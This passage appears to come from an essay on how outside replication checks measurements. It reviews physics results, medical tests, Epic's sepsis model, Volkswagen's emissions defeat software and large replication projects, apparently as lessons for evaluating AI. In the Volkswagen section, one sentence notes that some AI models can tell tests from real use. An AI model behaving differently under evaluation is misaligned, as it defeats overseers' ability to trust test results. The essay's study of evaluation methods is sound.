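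The measurement compared the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos with the shape of the proton pulses that produced them. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reports that both ends of the neutrinos' path had satellite receivers and atomic clocks, which the Swiss metrology institute had calibrated. Surveyors had measured the 730-kilometre distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond.

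Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 gave good reason to doubt OPERA's result. They had travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, and OPERA's excess was more than 10,000 times larger than that. However, the supernova neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so they did not strictly rule out the result.

The OPERA team repeated the measurement in late 2011 with very short pulses, which let them time each neutrino individually. They got about 60 nanoseconds again. This ruled out a mistake in matching neutrinos to the long pulses, but the repeat used the same timing system as the original.

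The main fault was that the 8.3-kilometre optical cable carrying the satellite time signal down to the detector was not plugged in properly. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), the bad connection delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds. A smaller clock error partly cancelled the delay's effect.

Two other detectors in the same laboratory provided the outside checks. ICARUS timed seven neutrinos from the same CERN beam and found that they travelled at the speed of light. LVD provided a more specific test, using cosmic-ray particles called muons that passed through both it and OPERA. Only about two a week took a suitable path, but there were years of records. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that the OPERA and LVD clocks differed by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 until the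 end of 2011, when the OPERA team found and fixed the faulty cable.

The ICARUS result showed that OPERA's measurement was wrong, and the muon data suggested that the fault was in the clock, but finding the faulty plug took people with access to the hardware. The episode lasted about six months. In May 2012 the OPERA team repeated the test with improved timing. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of 3 nanoseconds.

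### BICEP2's gravitational waves (2014–15)

The BICEP2 team looked for signs of gravitational waves in the oldest light in the sky. Many cosmologists think that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instant, and that this would have produced gravitational waves that left a faint swirling pattern in the light's polarisation. In March 2014 the team announced that it had found the pattern. *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) put the strength of the waves, expressed as a ratio called r, at 0.20 and rejected a value of zero at 7σ.

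The instrument was a small telescope at the South Pole with 512 detectors, all tuned to a frequency of 150 gigahertz. The team split its data in many ways and confirmed that the swirls were not coming from the telescope. But dust in our own galaxy also gives off polarised light, and telling the two apart takes measurements at more than one frequency. Using older data at 100 gigahertz, the team could disfavour dust at only 1.7σ. The 7σ result therefore meant that the swirls were very unlikely to be a chance fluctuation, but it was little evidence of where they came from.

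Within two months, outsiders had re-analysed the published data. Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region*, found that at 150 gigahertz a model with dust and no gravitational waves fitted about as well as one with waves and no dust. They also questioned the team's dust estimates, which relied on a Planck satellite map that had been shown at a conference and was not meant for quantitative use. The map probably included light from distant galaxies, which would make the dust look less polarised than it was.

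The BICEP2 team also had a second instrument, the Keck Array, made up of five receivers like BICEP2's. It observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency and measured the same excess. The agreement was evidence that the telescope worked, but dust would have produced the same excess in both instruments.

Planck's map at 353 gigahertz, where dust shines about 25 times as brightly as at 150, settled the matter. The two teams compared their maps, and *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) reported strong evidence for dust, no significant evidence for gravitational waves, and only an upper limit of 0.12 on r. The claim had lasted less than a year. BICEP2 had measured the sky correctly, but its team had misinterpreted the signal.

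### DAMA/LIBRA's dark matter (1997 to the present)

The DAMA group, also at Gran Sasso, first reported in 1997 that its detectors counted slightly more faint flashes in early summer than in winter. Theory predicts such a cycle if our galaxy is full of dark matter, because the Earth moves through the dark matter fastest in June. The cycle has persisted for more than 25 years. It measures about 10 counts per day per tonne of detector per kiloelectronvolt (keV) of energy, with a significance of 13.7σ.

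The detectors are sodium iodide crystals with a little thallium added, which flash when a particle strikes an atom inside them. The group still saw the cycle after it moved from its first set of about 100 kilograms of crystal to a new set of about 250 kilograms, called DAMA/LIBRA, and again after it later replaced the light sensors.

Xenon detectors millions of times more sensitive have found nothing. Supporters of the claim could reply that dark matter might interact with sodium or iodine but hardly at all with xenon. Two other groups therefore built detectors, ANAIS-112 in Spain and COSINE-100 in South Korea, from the same crystal material. The table gives the size of the yearly cycle, in the units above, for flashes between 1 and 6 keV.

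| Experiment | Yearly cycle |
|---|---|
| DAMA/LIBRA, second phase | 10.5 ± 1.1 |
| ANAIS-112, six years | −0.4 ± 2.5 |
| COSINE-100, full data | 1.7 ± 2.9 |
| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 combined | 0.5 ± 1.9 |

*Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-year ANAIS-112 result that conflicts with DAMA's at 4σ. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) finds a 4.7σ conflict using data from both COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112, but only 3.5σ if the energy range starts at 2 keV. ANAIS-112 stopped taking data in January 2026, by which time it had reached a sensitivity of about 5σ, according to *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026). The review *Hunting dark matter* (2026), from November, still gives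 the six-year result.

A null result means little if the detector could not have seen the signal, so the ANAIS team tested whether theirs could. They simulated 20,000 experiments like their own, with and without a cycle of DAMA's size, and their analysis recovered the right answer on average. A real cycle would have had a noticeable chance of staying hidden only if the detector's efficiency had varied by about 5 per cent, and the team measured variations of about 0.3 per cent.

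Nobody has found the fault, if there is one. One possible cause is the way the DAMA group subtracts the average count from each year's data. If the background drifts steadily, this subtraction leaves a sawtooth that looks like a yearly cycle. *An induced annual modulation signature in COSINE-100 data by DAMA/LIBRA's analysis method* (2022) reports that a similar method produced a significant cycle in the COSINE team's own data, but it peaked at almost the opposite time of year. The background would have to keep rising to produce DAMA's summer peak, whereas radioactive contamination normally decays. Outsiders can't settle this by re-analysis because the DAMA group, unlike the ANAIS and COSINE teams, has not released its data. After 29 years, the case against dark matter as the source of the cycle is strong, but the actual source is still unknown.

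### The muon measurement that held up

Muons are heavier relatives of electrons, and each one acts as a tiny magnet. Physicists call the strength of the magnet g. It is slightly more than 2, and the excess, known as g−2, is a sensitive test of particle theory. A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured the excess around 2000 to a precision of 0.54 parts per million. They sent muons round a magnetic ring 14 metres across and timed how fast the muons' magnetic axes turned.

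Brookhaven's value for the muon's anomalous magnetic moment was higher than theory predicted, so physicists wanted a second measurement. Brookhaven's storage ring went to Fermilab in 2013, where a team that included some Brookhaven veterans used it with a new muon beam and new detectors. The team also made the ring's magnetic field more uniform and measured the field again. Its first result, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), differed from Brookhaven's by about 0.4 parts per million. The standard error of that difference was 0.7 parts per million, so the two results agreed well. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, reduced the uncertainty to 0.127 parts per million, and the results still agreed.

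The Fermilab team also guarded against the expectation bias that misled Blondlot. Two people outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, so the analysts could not know their result until they had finished the analysis.

The agreement could not show whether the theoretical prediction was right. In 2021 the Fermilab value was 3.3σ above the prediction, but most of that gap disappeared when theorists revised the prediction in 2025.

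### What reuse of an instrument can confirm

In all five disputed cases, at least one repeat agreed with the original measurement. The table lists what each of those repeats shared with the original, and also includes the muon result.

| Case | Repeat that agreed | What it shared with the original | Check that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Sightings by other scientists | Judging a faint glow by eye, with a known expected result | Wood's removal of the prism |
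| Weber | His own later runs | His bars and his way of selecting events | Other groups' bars, the clock times |
| OPERA | Short-pulse run | The cable and clock | ICARUS, the muons in LVD |
| BICEP2 | Keck Array | Patch of sky, frequency, receiver design | Planck's map at 353 gigahertz |
| DAMA/LIBRA | The group's later detectors | Laboratory, team and analysis method | ANAIS-112, COSINE-100 |
| Muon g−2 | Fermilab | The ring | None so far |

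Repeating an experiment on the same instrument can confirm whatever the second team replaced or measured again. Fermilab's agreement with Brookhaven's result makes it unlikely that Brookhaven's beam, detectors or data analysis caused a large error. It is weaker evidence about the ring, which both experiments used. The Fermilab team's new measurements of the magnetic field help, but an unsuspected effect of the ring's design could have shifted both results. Physicists in Japan are building an experiment with a much smaller magnet and slower muons, which would test for such an effect.

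One advantage of reusing an instrument is that a disagreement is harder to explain away. When a new instrument disagrees with the old one, the first group can attribute the disagreement to some important difference between the two. Fermilab reused the ring, so nobody could have blamed a different ring if it had got a different number.

A crystal gives off less light when a particle hits a nucleus than when it hits an electron, and the ratio between the two is called the quenching factor. The DAMA group measured 0.30 for sodium, while tests on crystals like those in ANAIS-112 gave about 0.21, so the same collision could register at different energies in the two experiments. Martinez and colleagues report that the ANAIS results still conflicted with DAMA's at 4.2σ after the ANAIS team adjusted for this difference. But Amaré and colleagues say that DAMA's own crystals may need further tests.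 SABRE, a planned pair of detectors, would have one at Gran Sasso and one in Australia. A cycle caused by dark matter would peak in June at both sites, while one caused by the weather should not.

### Can replication settle a dispute about the instrument?

Collins concluded that replication could not settle the Weber dispute. A physicist whose bar recorded no waves might have shown that there were none, or might have built a bad bar. He could judge the bar only by whether it gave the right answer, which was the thing in dispute. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. It does not arise with a thermometer, because people already know what it should read in boiling water.

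In a summary of his 1981 paper on a Cardiff University website, Collins describes the null results as "essentially ambivalent". In his account, experiments alone could not settle the dispute, and it ended because physicists began to interpret these results publicly as strong evidence against Weber. Richard Garwin, who had built a bar detector at IBM, was the first to do so in print, and others followed.

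The physicist and historian Allan Franklin disagrees. His *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) argues that scientists can judge an instrument without first knowing the disputed answer. One way is calibration, feeding in a substitute signal of known size and checking whether it registers. Weber's critics did this by giving their bars small electrical pushes, and their method of analysis picked up the pushes better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape, which his method would detect better. So some critics also ran his method on their own data, and still found nothing.

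Collins answers that an electrical push is a fair substitute only if a gravitational wave affects a bar in a similar way, and that this similarity was an assumption. In his notes on the exchange, also on the Cardiff University site, he says that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the electrical calibration.

Franklin has the stronger argument about the Weber case. Weber could have rejected the calibration, but the program error and the clock times did not depend on it. His own standard was that a wave must shake both bars at once, yet his method found a signal by matching events that were four hours apart. Recognizing that mistake requires no theory of gravitational waves and no view on whose bar was best.

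Collins is right on the narrower point that the null results alone left Weber room to argue, and more of them from similar bars would have left him the same room. Physicists also had to judge when the remaining excuses had become too unlikely to take seriously, and calibration could not settle that question. Independent evidence has since supported their judgement. In 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States recorded the first confirmed gravitational wave, which was far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

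## Case histories from medicine and industry: tests put to use before outsiders had repeated them

The physicists' errors did little harm outside physics because nobody else had to act on them, but doctors, hospitals and regulators routinely act on measurements. In each of the four cases below, the makers of a medical test or a product also measured how well it worked, and it reached the public, or came close, before outsiders had repeated the measurement. Like the physics cases, these four can't show how often such measurements fail.

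### An ovarian cancer test with near-perfect scores (2002–04)

More than 80 per cent of ovarian cancer patients already have advanced disease at diagnosis, and only about 35 per cent of those patients survive another five years, compared with over 90 per cent of patients diagnosed at the earliest stage. In February 2002, Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues reported a blood test that seemed to detect the disease at every stage. The team included scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Cancer Institute (NCI) and the company Correlogic.

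The test used mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by mass and electrical charge and plots the amount of each. Each blood sample produced a graph with 15,200 points. A computer program searched for a few points that would separate 50 women with cancer from 50 without, and selected five. The team then tried these five points on 116 new samples, without telling the operators which women had cancer. The test identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 other women as cancer-free.

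Correlogic began developing a commercial version called OvaCheck, and two large laboratory companies planned to sell it in 2004. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) notes that OvaCheck used a different form of mass spectrometry. The published accuracy had therefore not been measured on the product that women would have bought.

The inventors had put their data online, so outsiders could re-analyse it. Keith Baggerly, Jeffrey Morris and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, studied three sets of graphs: the original, a second from the same blood on a different type of chip, and a third from new blood samples. In the third set, two points were enough to separate the cancer patients from the others perfectly. One of these was at 2.79 on the mass scale, far below the mass of a single amino acid, where the instrument should record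 only noise. If the noise differed between the two groups, the laboratory had probably handled their samples differently. Sorace and Zhan had independently found the same kind of signal in 2003.

The inventors replied that they had mixed the two groups' samples at random, and that the low-mass signal might be real biology. They also cited another group's finding that 18 points chosen from the second set worked perfectly on the third. *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (Baggerly, Coombes and Morris, 2007) showed that 18 points chosen at random did almost as well. At 13 of the original 18 points, the difference between patients and healthy women also reversed between the two sets, which should not happen if the difference is a real sign of cancer. By December 2004 the inventors had stated on their own website that the third set's samples "were not randomized". In a later experiment,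 the laboratory ran all the healthy samples before all the cancer samples, and the machine broke down partway through. The inventors said they had planned that order, but it made the effects of machine drift impossible to distinguish from those of cancer.

Hiding the diagnoses protected the original study from the kind of expectation that misled Blondlot, but not from a difference in handling that affected both the first 100 samples and the 116 used to check them. The second set appeared to confirm the first because both had the same fault.

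In July 2004 the FDA told Correlogic that OvaCheck was subject to its medical device rules. Correlogic disagreed, but the test never went on sale. It could have done a lot of harm even if the published accuracy had been right. If one woman in 2,500 has ovarian cancer, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy women would raise about 125 false alarms for every cancer it found. Doctors usually need surgery to confirm the diagnosis. In the study, 94 per cent of the women with positive results had cancer, but only because 43 per cent of the women tested had it.

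### Duke University's chemotherapy signatures (2006–11)

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for choosing the chemotherapy drug most likely to work for each patient. They compared the types of laboratory-grown cancer cells that were most sensitive to a drug with those that were most resistant, and looked for genes whose activity differed between the two groups. They used these genes as a "signature" to predict how a patient's tumour would respond. A later paper suggested that the method could raise the response rate in one group of breast cancer patients from 44 to 70 per cent.

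Doctors at MD Anderson wanted to use the method and asked Baggerly and Coombes to examine it. The data were public, but the published description was too vague to follow. The two statisticians had to work backwards, trying different genes and cell types until they could reproduce the published charts. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines*, describe what they found:

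- For two drugs, every gene that came out of the software was off by one row in the published list, so the list named the wrong genes.
- The data for the drug doxorubicin had the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" the wrong way round. A cell type named for its resistance to the drug was in the sensitive group.
- Only 84 of the 122 patient samples used to check the doxorubicin signature were distinct. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.
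- Four genes that made the signature for the drug cisplatin look biologically plausible had not come from the software. The chips that supplied the data did not even measure two of them.

Baggerly and Coombes also tried to reproduce the best result for a single drug. Its published AUC, the chance that a patient who responds to the drug gets a higher score than one who doesn't, was 0.943 out of a possible 1. The closest reconstruction gave 0.348, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

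The Duke team said the mistakes were clerical and did not affect the tests. It issued two corrections, but the corrected doxorubicin list still had 15 duplicates among its 95 entries, and six of these had contradictory labels. Meanwhile, Duke had started three trials in which doctors used the signatures to choose patients' drugs. According to the Institute of Medicine, 127 people with breast or lung cancer had joined them by July 2010. Duke's ethics board had considered the risk low because the signatures were used only to choose between standard treatments. But a signature with reversed labels would lead doctors to choose the drug less likely to help the patient.

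In autumn 2009, after the NCI raised concerns, Duke suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the evidence. They concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. But the reviewers also wrote that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings. They believed one signature was not in use, but doctors in one of the trials were using it to choose drugs. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report that all the validation samples in some newly posted data were mislabeled. Duke's leaders did not pass it on to the reviewers because they feared it would bias the review.

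The NCI then asked for the data and code behind the cisplatin signature, could not reproduce the results, and demanded the original records. When the Duke statistician William Barry found them, they did not match the data the NCI had received. The signature's apparent success disappeared once he used the correct figures. In another set of 133 patients, 24 had the wrong outcome recorded, 12 in each direction, so the totals still matched the hospital's and checking them alone would not have revealed the errors.

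Duke ended the trials between November 2010 and February 2011, and the team retracted its main papers. In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by using false data. The case therefore involved both undisclosed processing and falsification, but the errors Baggerly and Coombes had found were enough to justify stopping the trials without showing which of the two had caused each error.

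### The rules of 2012

The NCI asked the Institute of Medicine to work out how such tests should reach patients. The Institute of Medicine recommended the following order:

1. Researchers fix the test. They write down the whole calculation and stop changing it.
2. They make the data and computer code available so that outsiders can check the result.
3. They confirm the test on samples that played no part in building it, preferably without knowing the patients' outcomes. A certified clinical laboratory then validates it.
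4. Only then do doctors use it to guide treatment in a trial. If anyone changes the test, it goes back to the validation stage.

The other steps depend on the first, because nobody can replicate a test that keeps changing. The Duke team was still changing its models when it evaluated them, and it used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours.

The committee allowed researchers to skip the independent samples at first in exceptional circumstances, though this would make a later failure more likely. It also allowed companies to show their code to the FDA, or describe it in a publication, instead of releasing it. That is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets if the regulator looks closely, but at the time laboratories could offer many tests of their own without FDA review.

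Independent checks can show that a test is useful but less predictive than first reported. MammaPrint measures 70 genes to predict whether breast cancer will spread after surgery. In an early study of 295 patients, those whom the test put in the high-risk group developed distant tumours at 5.1 times the rate of the others. But 61 of these patients had also supplied samples for building the test. A later study used 307 new patients from five European centres, with outside statisticians and auditors, and found a ratio of 2.3. Longer follow-up may explain part of the drop. The FDA cleared the test in 2007, but doctors relying on the first figure would have greatly overestimated its predictive power.

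### Epic's sepsis model (2018–26)

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients treated sooner are more likely to survive. Epic Systems makes the medical-records software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had built and tested the model on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

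Three years later, in the best-known outside check, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran the model on the records of about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

Part of the gap came from what Epic had measured. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, but doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. A model that picks up on those suspicions can score well while giving doctors little help. Epic had also identified sepsis cases from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The rest of the gap probably came from differences between hospitals. Outside checks of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient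 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figure may have been accurate for the hospitals it studied but wrong for many of its customers.

Epic objected that the Michigan team had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection is fair for the missed cases and false alarms, which depend on the alert level, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which covers every possible alert level. Retraining the model on local patients might have raised the AUC. Epic's second version, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

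Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, and this time outsiders broadly confirmed the figure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. On the same patients, the new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old model's from 0.65 to 0.84. An outside team testing the old model at only one of these health systems could have concluded that Epic was right or that it was badly wrong, depending on which system it chose.

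Even the new model is less useful than its AUC suggests. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The alert level needed to catch that share was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another. The study also left out 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore the score in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count. It did not measure whether the new model saved lives. By August 2025, before this first multi-centre check appeared, 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

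### Volkswagen's diesel engines (2008–15)

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the emissions test required to sell a new car in the United States. In this test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments measure the exhaust. Manufacturers do most of this testing themselves, and the government repeats a sample of the tests.

The cars passed because their software could detect when they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

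A small research project exposed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions in everyday use. The award was about $69,000, roughly a third of what the engineers had proposed (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). They fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them around California, taking one on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres that reached Washington State. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times.

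The engineers also put the two Volkswagens through the standard test at the California regulator's laboratory, and both cars met the limit. The laboratory was independent, its instruments worked and its staff were honest, but it still got Volkswagen's false result. Any other laboratory would have got the same result, because the software responded to the test conditions regardless of who ran the test. Copying the official procedure more exactly would have made the software more likely to detect the test. Some AI models can also tell tests from real use, so repeating a developer's test exactly could have the same weakness.

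The road results did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating, because hills, traffic and cold weather all raise emissions, and other companies' diesels also did worse on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2014) gathered data from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and found that most exceeded their limits. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update it said would solve the problem. The California regulator then designed a new laboratory test that repeated one part of the official schedule. Emissions kept rising during the test, which hills and weather could not explain.

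Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide. The company later pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from the cars in the United States would cause about 60 early deaths there.

The West Virginia engineers have kept testing cars both in the laboratory and on the road. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) describes how they tested five Fiat Chrysler vehicles both ways. Using the same car for both tests rules out a faulty car as the cause of any difference between the results. But five years after the scandal, ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered cheating software among the possibilities nobody could rule out.

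### Which kind of replication catches which fault

The four false or misleading results had different causes, and no single kind of replication was the best check for all of them.

| Case | Main cause | Re-analysis | Re-run | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer test | Honest error in handling samples | Found it | Misses it if the laboratory handles the samples the same way | Finds it, given new samples in random order |
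| Duke signatures | Undisclosed processing and false data | Found the processing errors, but needed original records to find the false data | Misses it if the labels and data are the same | Finds it, given new patients |
| Epic's first model | Different hospitals and a poor definition of sepsis | May expose the definition, but not the drop at new hospitals | Misses it at the original hospitals | Found it |
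| Volkswagen | Deliberate deception | Misses it | Misses it | Found it |

Only independent measurement can catch all four, and it catches deliberate deception only if the developer can't predict the new conditions. It doesn't show why results disagree, so Epic could blame poor tuning and Volkswagen could blame driving conditions. Re-analysis gave more specific findings in the two cancer cases, such as a patient listed four times with contradictory labels, which is hard to explain away.

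The cases also differ in how early an outsider could have checked the work. The West Virginia engineers could test any Volkswagen on the market, and the Michigan team had its own hospital's records, but both had to wait until the product was in use. The ovarian cancer data were online two years before the planned launch, and Baggerly and Coombes were questioning Duke's work by November 2006, before the first trial began. To check a product before its release, an outsider needs the developer to share either the data or the product.

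## Large replication projects: how often instrument-based findings hold up

In a large replication project, researchers choose many findings by a fixed rule, try to repeat them all and publish every result. Biologists have done this with published experiments and commercial products. Other projects gave many teams the same data or samples and measured how much their answers differed.

### Published laboratory experiments

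Two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, reported confirming only 25 and 11 per cent of the promising findings they tried to repeat, but they released very little about the studies or their methods. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was later carried out in the open, from 2013 to 2020. Its organisers selected 53 of the most cited and most widely read cancer papers from 2010 to 2012, and planned to repeat 193 experiments that supported the papers' main conclusions.

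*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the replication team completed 50 of 193 experiments. None of the 193 was described fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the original authors. In one of the worst cases, the paper left out how many tumour cells to inject into each mouse and on which days to take measurements. A laboratory that guesses such details may get a different result for that reason alone. For 32 per cent of the experiments, the original authors did not reply or gave no useful help. Outside experts reviewed the completed instructions before work began, but two-thirds of the experiments that started still needed changes. One needed them because the mice did not grow the required tumours. The work took nearly four years per paper on average and cost about $53,000 per experiment.

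Most experiments measured several effects, such as a drug's effect on tumour size and on survival. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared the replication effects with the original ones in seven ways. The table gives the results for effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave numbers for.

| Criterion for success | Share of effects that met it |
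|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 79% |
| Statistically significant when both sets of data are combined | 62% |
| Within the range predicted for a repeat of the original | 58% |
| Statistically significant and in the same direction | 43% |
| New effect within the original's confidence interval | 43% |
| Original effect within the new confidence interval | 18% |
| At least as large as the original | 3% |

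The replication rate for this project therefore depends on the criterion used. Errington and colleagues counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three of five criteria, and 40 per cent of the positive effects did. The median effect shrank by 85 per cent, from 2.96 standard deviations to 0.43. If the original effects had been accurate, about 87 per cent of the replications should have been significant in the same direction, but 43 per cent were. Nobody knows whether the 50 completed experiments were typical of the 193 originally planned.

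The newest large laboratory project, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, avoided famous papers. Its organisers searched Brazilian publications from 1998 to 2017 for three common methods: a dye test of whether cells are alive, a test of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. They chose 20 experiments for each method, all cheap and using materials that anyone could buy. A reviewer for eLife, which published the study, thought this sample might represent the wider literature better than those of earlier projects. Laboratories produced valid replications of 45 of the 60 experiments. Between 20 and 44 per cent of the results held up, depending on the criterion, and the median difference between groups fell from 80 per cent in the original experiments to 8 per cent in the replications. These simple, cheap experiments did no better than the difficult ones in the cancer project.

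### Products that outsiders tested

Antibodies are proteins that bind to other proteins, and biologists buy them to detect a particular protein in a sample. Testing them resembles outside testing of AI models more closely than repeating a published experiment does, because an outsider checks a seller's claim about a product. Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested 614 commercial antibodies for 65 human proteins in *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance*. Charities, academics and companies chose the proteins without regard to which antibodies existed, and ten manufacturers supplied antibodies from their own catalogues.

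The team tested each antibody on ordinary cells and on matching cells that could not make the target protein, so any signal from the second group was false. Manufacturers had recommended 578 of the antibodies for Western blotting, which separates the proteins in a sample by size. Of these, 44 per cent detected only their target, 35 per cent also detected other proteins, and 21 per cent failed. For immunofluorescence, which shows where a protein is inside a cell, an antibody succeeded if its signal was at least 1.5 times as strong in the ordinary cells as in the others. Only 39 per cent of the 293 antibodies recommended for this use succeeded.

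The results conflicted with the manufacturers' recommendations for 409 antibodies. By the time Ayoubi and colleagues published, the companies had withdrawn 73 of these from sale and changed their advice on another 153. These changes are good evidence that outside tests can change what companies do, but weaker evidence that all of those antibodies were bad. Most antibody products earn less than $5,000 in total, so a company may find it cheaper to drop one than to defend it.

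A manufacturer's testing method helped predict whether its claims about an antibody would hold up. Ayoubi and colleagues confirmed 16 of the 20 antibodies that manufacturers had recommended for immunofluorescence after testing them on cells in which the target protein was missing or reduced. They confirmed only 38 per cent of those recommended on indirect evidence, such as whether the signal matched what was already known about the protein. An outside evaluator choosing which AI results to check could likewise start with those based on the weakest internal tests.

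### One dataset, many analysts

Different analysts can get different answers from the same data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, each team had to answer nine yes/no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the task.

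The share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6 per cent on some questions to 84 per cent on another, according to figures in the commentary *The Failure of Blobology*. On five of the nine questions, it was between 22 and 37 per cent. At 37 per cent, two teams picked at random will disagree nearly half the time. The commentary points out that forcing each team to answer yes or no was a source of divergence. That is a fair criticism, since two similar results can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, but a company that compares a score with a threshold faces the same problem.

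Teams agreed more in a similar project on brain imaging with near-infrared light. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports that at least 80 per cent of 38 teams agreed on five of seven questions about the group as a whole.

### Laboratories that shared a plan

The MicroArray Quality Control project shows that laboratories can agree closely when they use microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Earlier comparisons had given mixed results, and *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* describes one in which the choice of laboratory could affect results more than the make of chip. The FDA started the project in 2005 to find out whether microarrays were reliable enough for regulators to use.

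The project's organisers prepared four samples from two reference batches of genetic material, two pure and two mixed in known proportions, instead of selecting published findings to repeat. *Reproducibility of microarray data* reports that three laboratories generally tested each of seven types of chip, and that every laboratory measured each sample five times. Success meant little variation within and between laboratories, and agreement between types of chip on which genes differed in activity. *Performance comparison of two microarray platforms to assess differential gene expression* summarises the results as relatively low variation between laboratories and high agreement between chips on thousands of genes.

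Laboratories using a complicated instrument got matching results when they worked from common samples and a common plan. The project had no comparison group working without the plan, so it is unclear how much of the agreement was due to the plan. The project also tested only the measuring and didn't try to answer a biological question, so it doesn't address errors like the mislabelled data at Duke, which reliable chips could not have prevented.

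### Was the second team at fault?

A researcher whose finding fails to replicate can always reply that the second team did the work badly. This is sometimes true, and the projects dealt with the objection in different ways.

The cancer project hired laboratories with no stake in the outcome, used original materials where it could, and had experts review each plan before the experiment. The journal always invited the original authors to join that review. Reviewing plans in advance made later excuses easier to recognise. In one case, the replicators could not get all of the original types of cancer cell, and the reviewers raised no concern about substitutes beforehand. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the substitutes might explain the result. They also questioned the timing of an experiment, although it matched the original. The replicators reported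 these possibilities but refused to call their result inconclusive.

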